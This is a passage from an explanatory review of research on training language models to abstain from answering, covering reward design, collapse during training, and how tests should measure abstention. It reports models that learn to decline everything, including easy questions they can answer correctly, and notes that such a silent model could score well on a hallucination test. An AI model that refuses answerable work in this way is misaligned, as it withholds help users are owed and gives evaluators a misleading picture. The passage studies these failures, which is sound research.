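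That variant had learned to abstain but not to adjust to the stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced its coverage by only 2.0 points. Coverage fell by 2.2 points in a control variant, where the prompts stated different thresholds but the reward always used 0.75. Basing the reward on the stated threshold therefore did not make the model respond to it more.

Dividing by the standard deviation can't be the only obstacle, because Terven and colleagues had also left out that step. They point to another obstacle, which is that when every response in a group is an answer, changing *t* shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the average cancels the shift. Only groups that mix answers and abstentions carry information about the stakes. Scale may also matter, since Terven and colleagues trained on 504 questions and three thresholds, while He and colleagues used 30,000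 examples and thresholds from across the range.

Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate selector, a copy of the model trained only to judge whether an answer was right. Compared with a filter based on the original model's judgement, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The selector's coverage fell from about 41% at the lower threshold to 21% at the higher one. But on another question set, NQ-Open, it scored slightly worse than always abstaining, much as Moon's filter had failed on PopQA.

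Moon also trained the final version of OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold it had not seen, it answered 17% of questions, when it should have answered more than the 31% it answered at 0.5. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this. But when Moon asked for a reply of a few words, the model went back to answering 93% of questions. It had learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt, which a test using only that prompt would not have revealed.

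### Training that ends in silence

Penalties for errors can also teach a model to decline everything. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on all of them. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles reached 97% after about 80 training steps, then fell to 10% by step 300, while abstention on the hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Testing that model at step 80 would have given the wrong impression of what it could do.

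*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the problem starts. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scores higher. The model then abstains more, so it produces fewer of the right answers that could reverse this. In tests with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.0% of one set of factual questions and got 11.9% right, down from 23.0% before training. The paper's remedy rewards an abstention only if none of the model's sampled answers was right. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave more right answers than the three-level reward (42.7% against 34.9%) but also more wrong ones (16.7% against 11.5%), so it is the better choice only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 1.5 times the reward for a right one.

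In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed that training can collapse so that a model stops answering questions it can answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions for which answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten steps, its median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. Training on the hard questions had therefore taught the model to abstain on the easy ones too.

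The model then had trouble recovering. If it answers with probability *a*, the reward changes its tendency to answer by an amount proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). This factor is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 and about 0.001 when *a* is 0.001, so learning becomes about 250 times slower. Developers usually also train a model to stay close to its original behaviour, but the effect of that training is scaled by the same factor, so it weakens too. The average reward still rises towards zero as the model stops losing points, which makes the training record look like progress. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

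Penalizing errors doesn't always cause this collapse. Che and colleagues' proof requires certain conditions, including that answering everything loses points on average. Llama 3.1 8B didn't meet that condition in the retrieval experiment above, since it already gave more right answers than wrong ones. The researchers also avoided the collapse by having the model always answer and report its confidence, then deciding after training which answers to release.

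### One example

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, changed a model's behaviour by training it on a single problem. The task was to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call whose price drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem left out the opening rate. The researchers made two copies of a reasoning model and told one to abstain if a question was unanswerable. The other attempted the problem without that instruction, and training moved its choice of each next word closer to what the instructed copy would have chosen. They made ten updates, each based on 32 attempts, and never gave the model a correct answer or a label marking the problem as unanswerable.

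They then tested the trained copy without any instruction to abstain, on 744 problems in maths, history and science:

| Qwen3-4B | Answerable problems solved | Answerable problems declined | Unanswerable problems declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6% | 0% | 47.0% |
| With the instruction, no training | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| After training on one problem | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

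The training example had to lack necessary information. When Li and Gu restored the opening rate and trained on the resulting solvable problem, the model declined only 45.8% of the unanswerable problems. The example did not have to involve arithmetic, since training on short templates with missing information and no maths raised the share declined to 76.7% on average. The smallest model they trained, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved much less, from 53.5% to 64.1%.

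Training on one payphone problem can't have taught the model to find gaps in history and graduate-level science. Li and Gu's probes of its internal activity suggest that it detected missing premises as well before training as after. Before training, when the model wrote in its reasoning that a premise was missing, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time. Training cut that rate almost tenfold, so it mostly improved the model's control over whether it answered. A definition can reasonably give credit for control, because a system that notices a gap and invents something to fill it has failed at the task. But if ten updates can raise a score from 47% to 86%, a low score is poor evidence that the system can't notice gaps.

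The trained model declines 39 more of every 100 unanswerable problems, but it also solves 3.5 fewer of every 100 answerable ones. If each added refusal counts as much as each lost solution, the training helps overall only when at least about 8% of the problems are unanswerable.

### Three things a test should report

Moon recommends that tests with stated rules report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. The 100-question system from earlier sections shows why all three are necessary. Suppose one version adjusts to the penalty, another always answers its 50 strongest questions, and a third answers 50 at random:

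| Version | Declined, *L* = 1/3 | Declined, *L* = 3 | Right answers withheld, *L* = 3 | Score, *L* = 1/3 | Score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to the penalty | 20 | 50 | 17 | 53 | 30 |
| Always answers its strongest 50 | 50 | 50 | 17 | 43 | 30 |
| Answers 50 at random | 50 | 50 | 31 | 25 | −26 |

At *L* = 3, all three decline half the questions. A tester can detect the fixed habit by changing the penalty, and the random choice by looking at the declined questions. The tester can count the right answers a model withholds by asking the same questions again and requiring an answer each time. The tester can also reword the prompt, since one added line undid the abstention that Moon had trained into OLMo 3.

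The choice of questions to decline is the hardest of these to measure. Moon compared each model's abstentions with those it would have made if it had followed its own judgement of whether its answers were right. On average, the models withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than they would have by following that judgement. The figure ranged from 1 to 15 depending on how Moon treated answers that changed from one prompt to another. What counts as declining can also depend on the grading method. When a language model graded one reasoning model's replies by their meaning, it counted 20% as abstentions, while a rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" counted 1%.

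A definition of general intelligence should give credit for how a model adjusts its abstentions to the stakes and which questions it declines, not for how often it abstains, because a developer can set the abstention rate almost at will through the reward or a line in the prompt. Che and colleagues' silent model could pass Hendrycks and colleagues' test for false recall if that test defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions. Listing the questions the model declined would show that it can answer them correctly at least 94% of the time.
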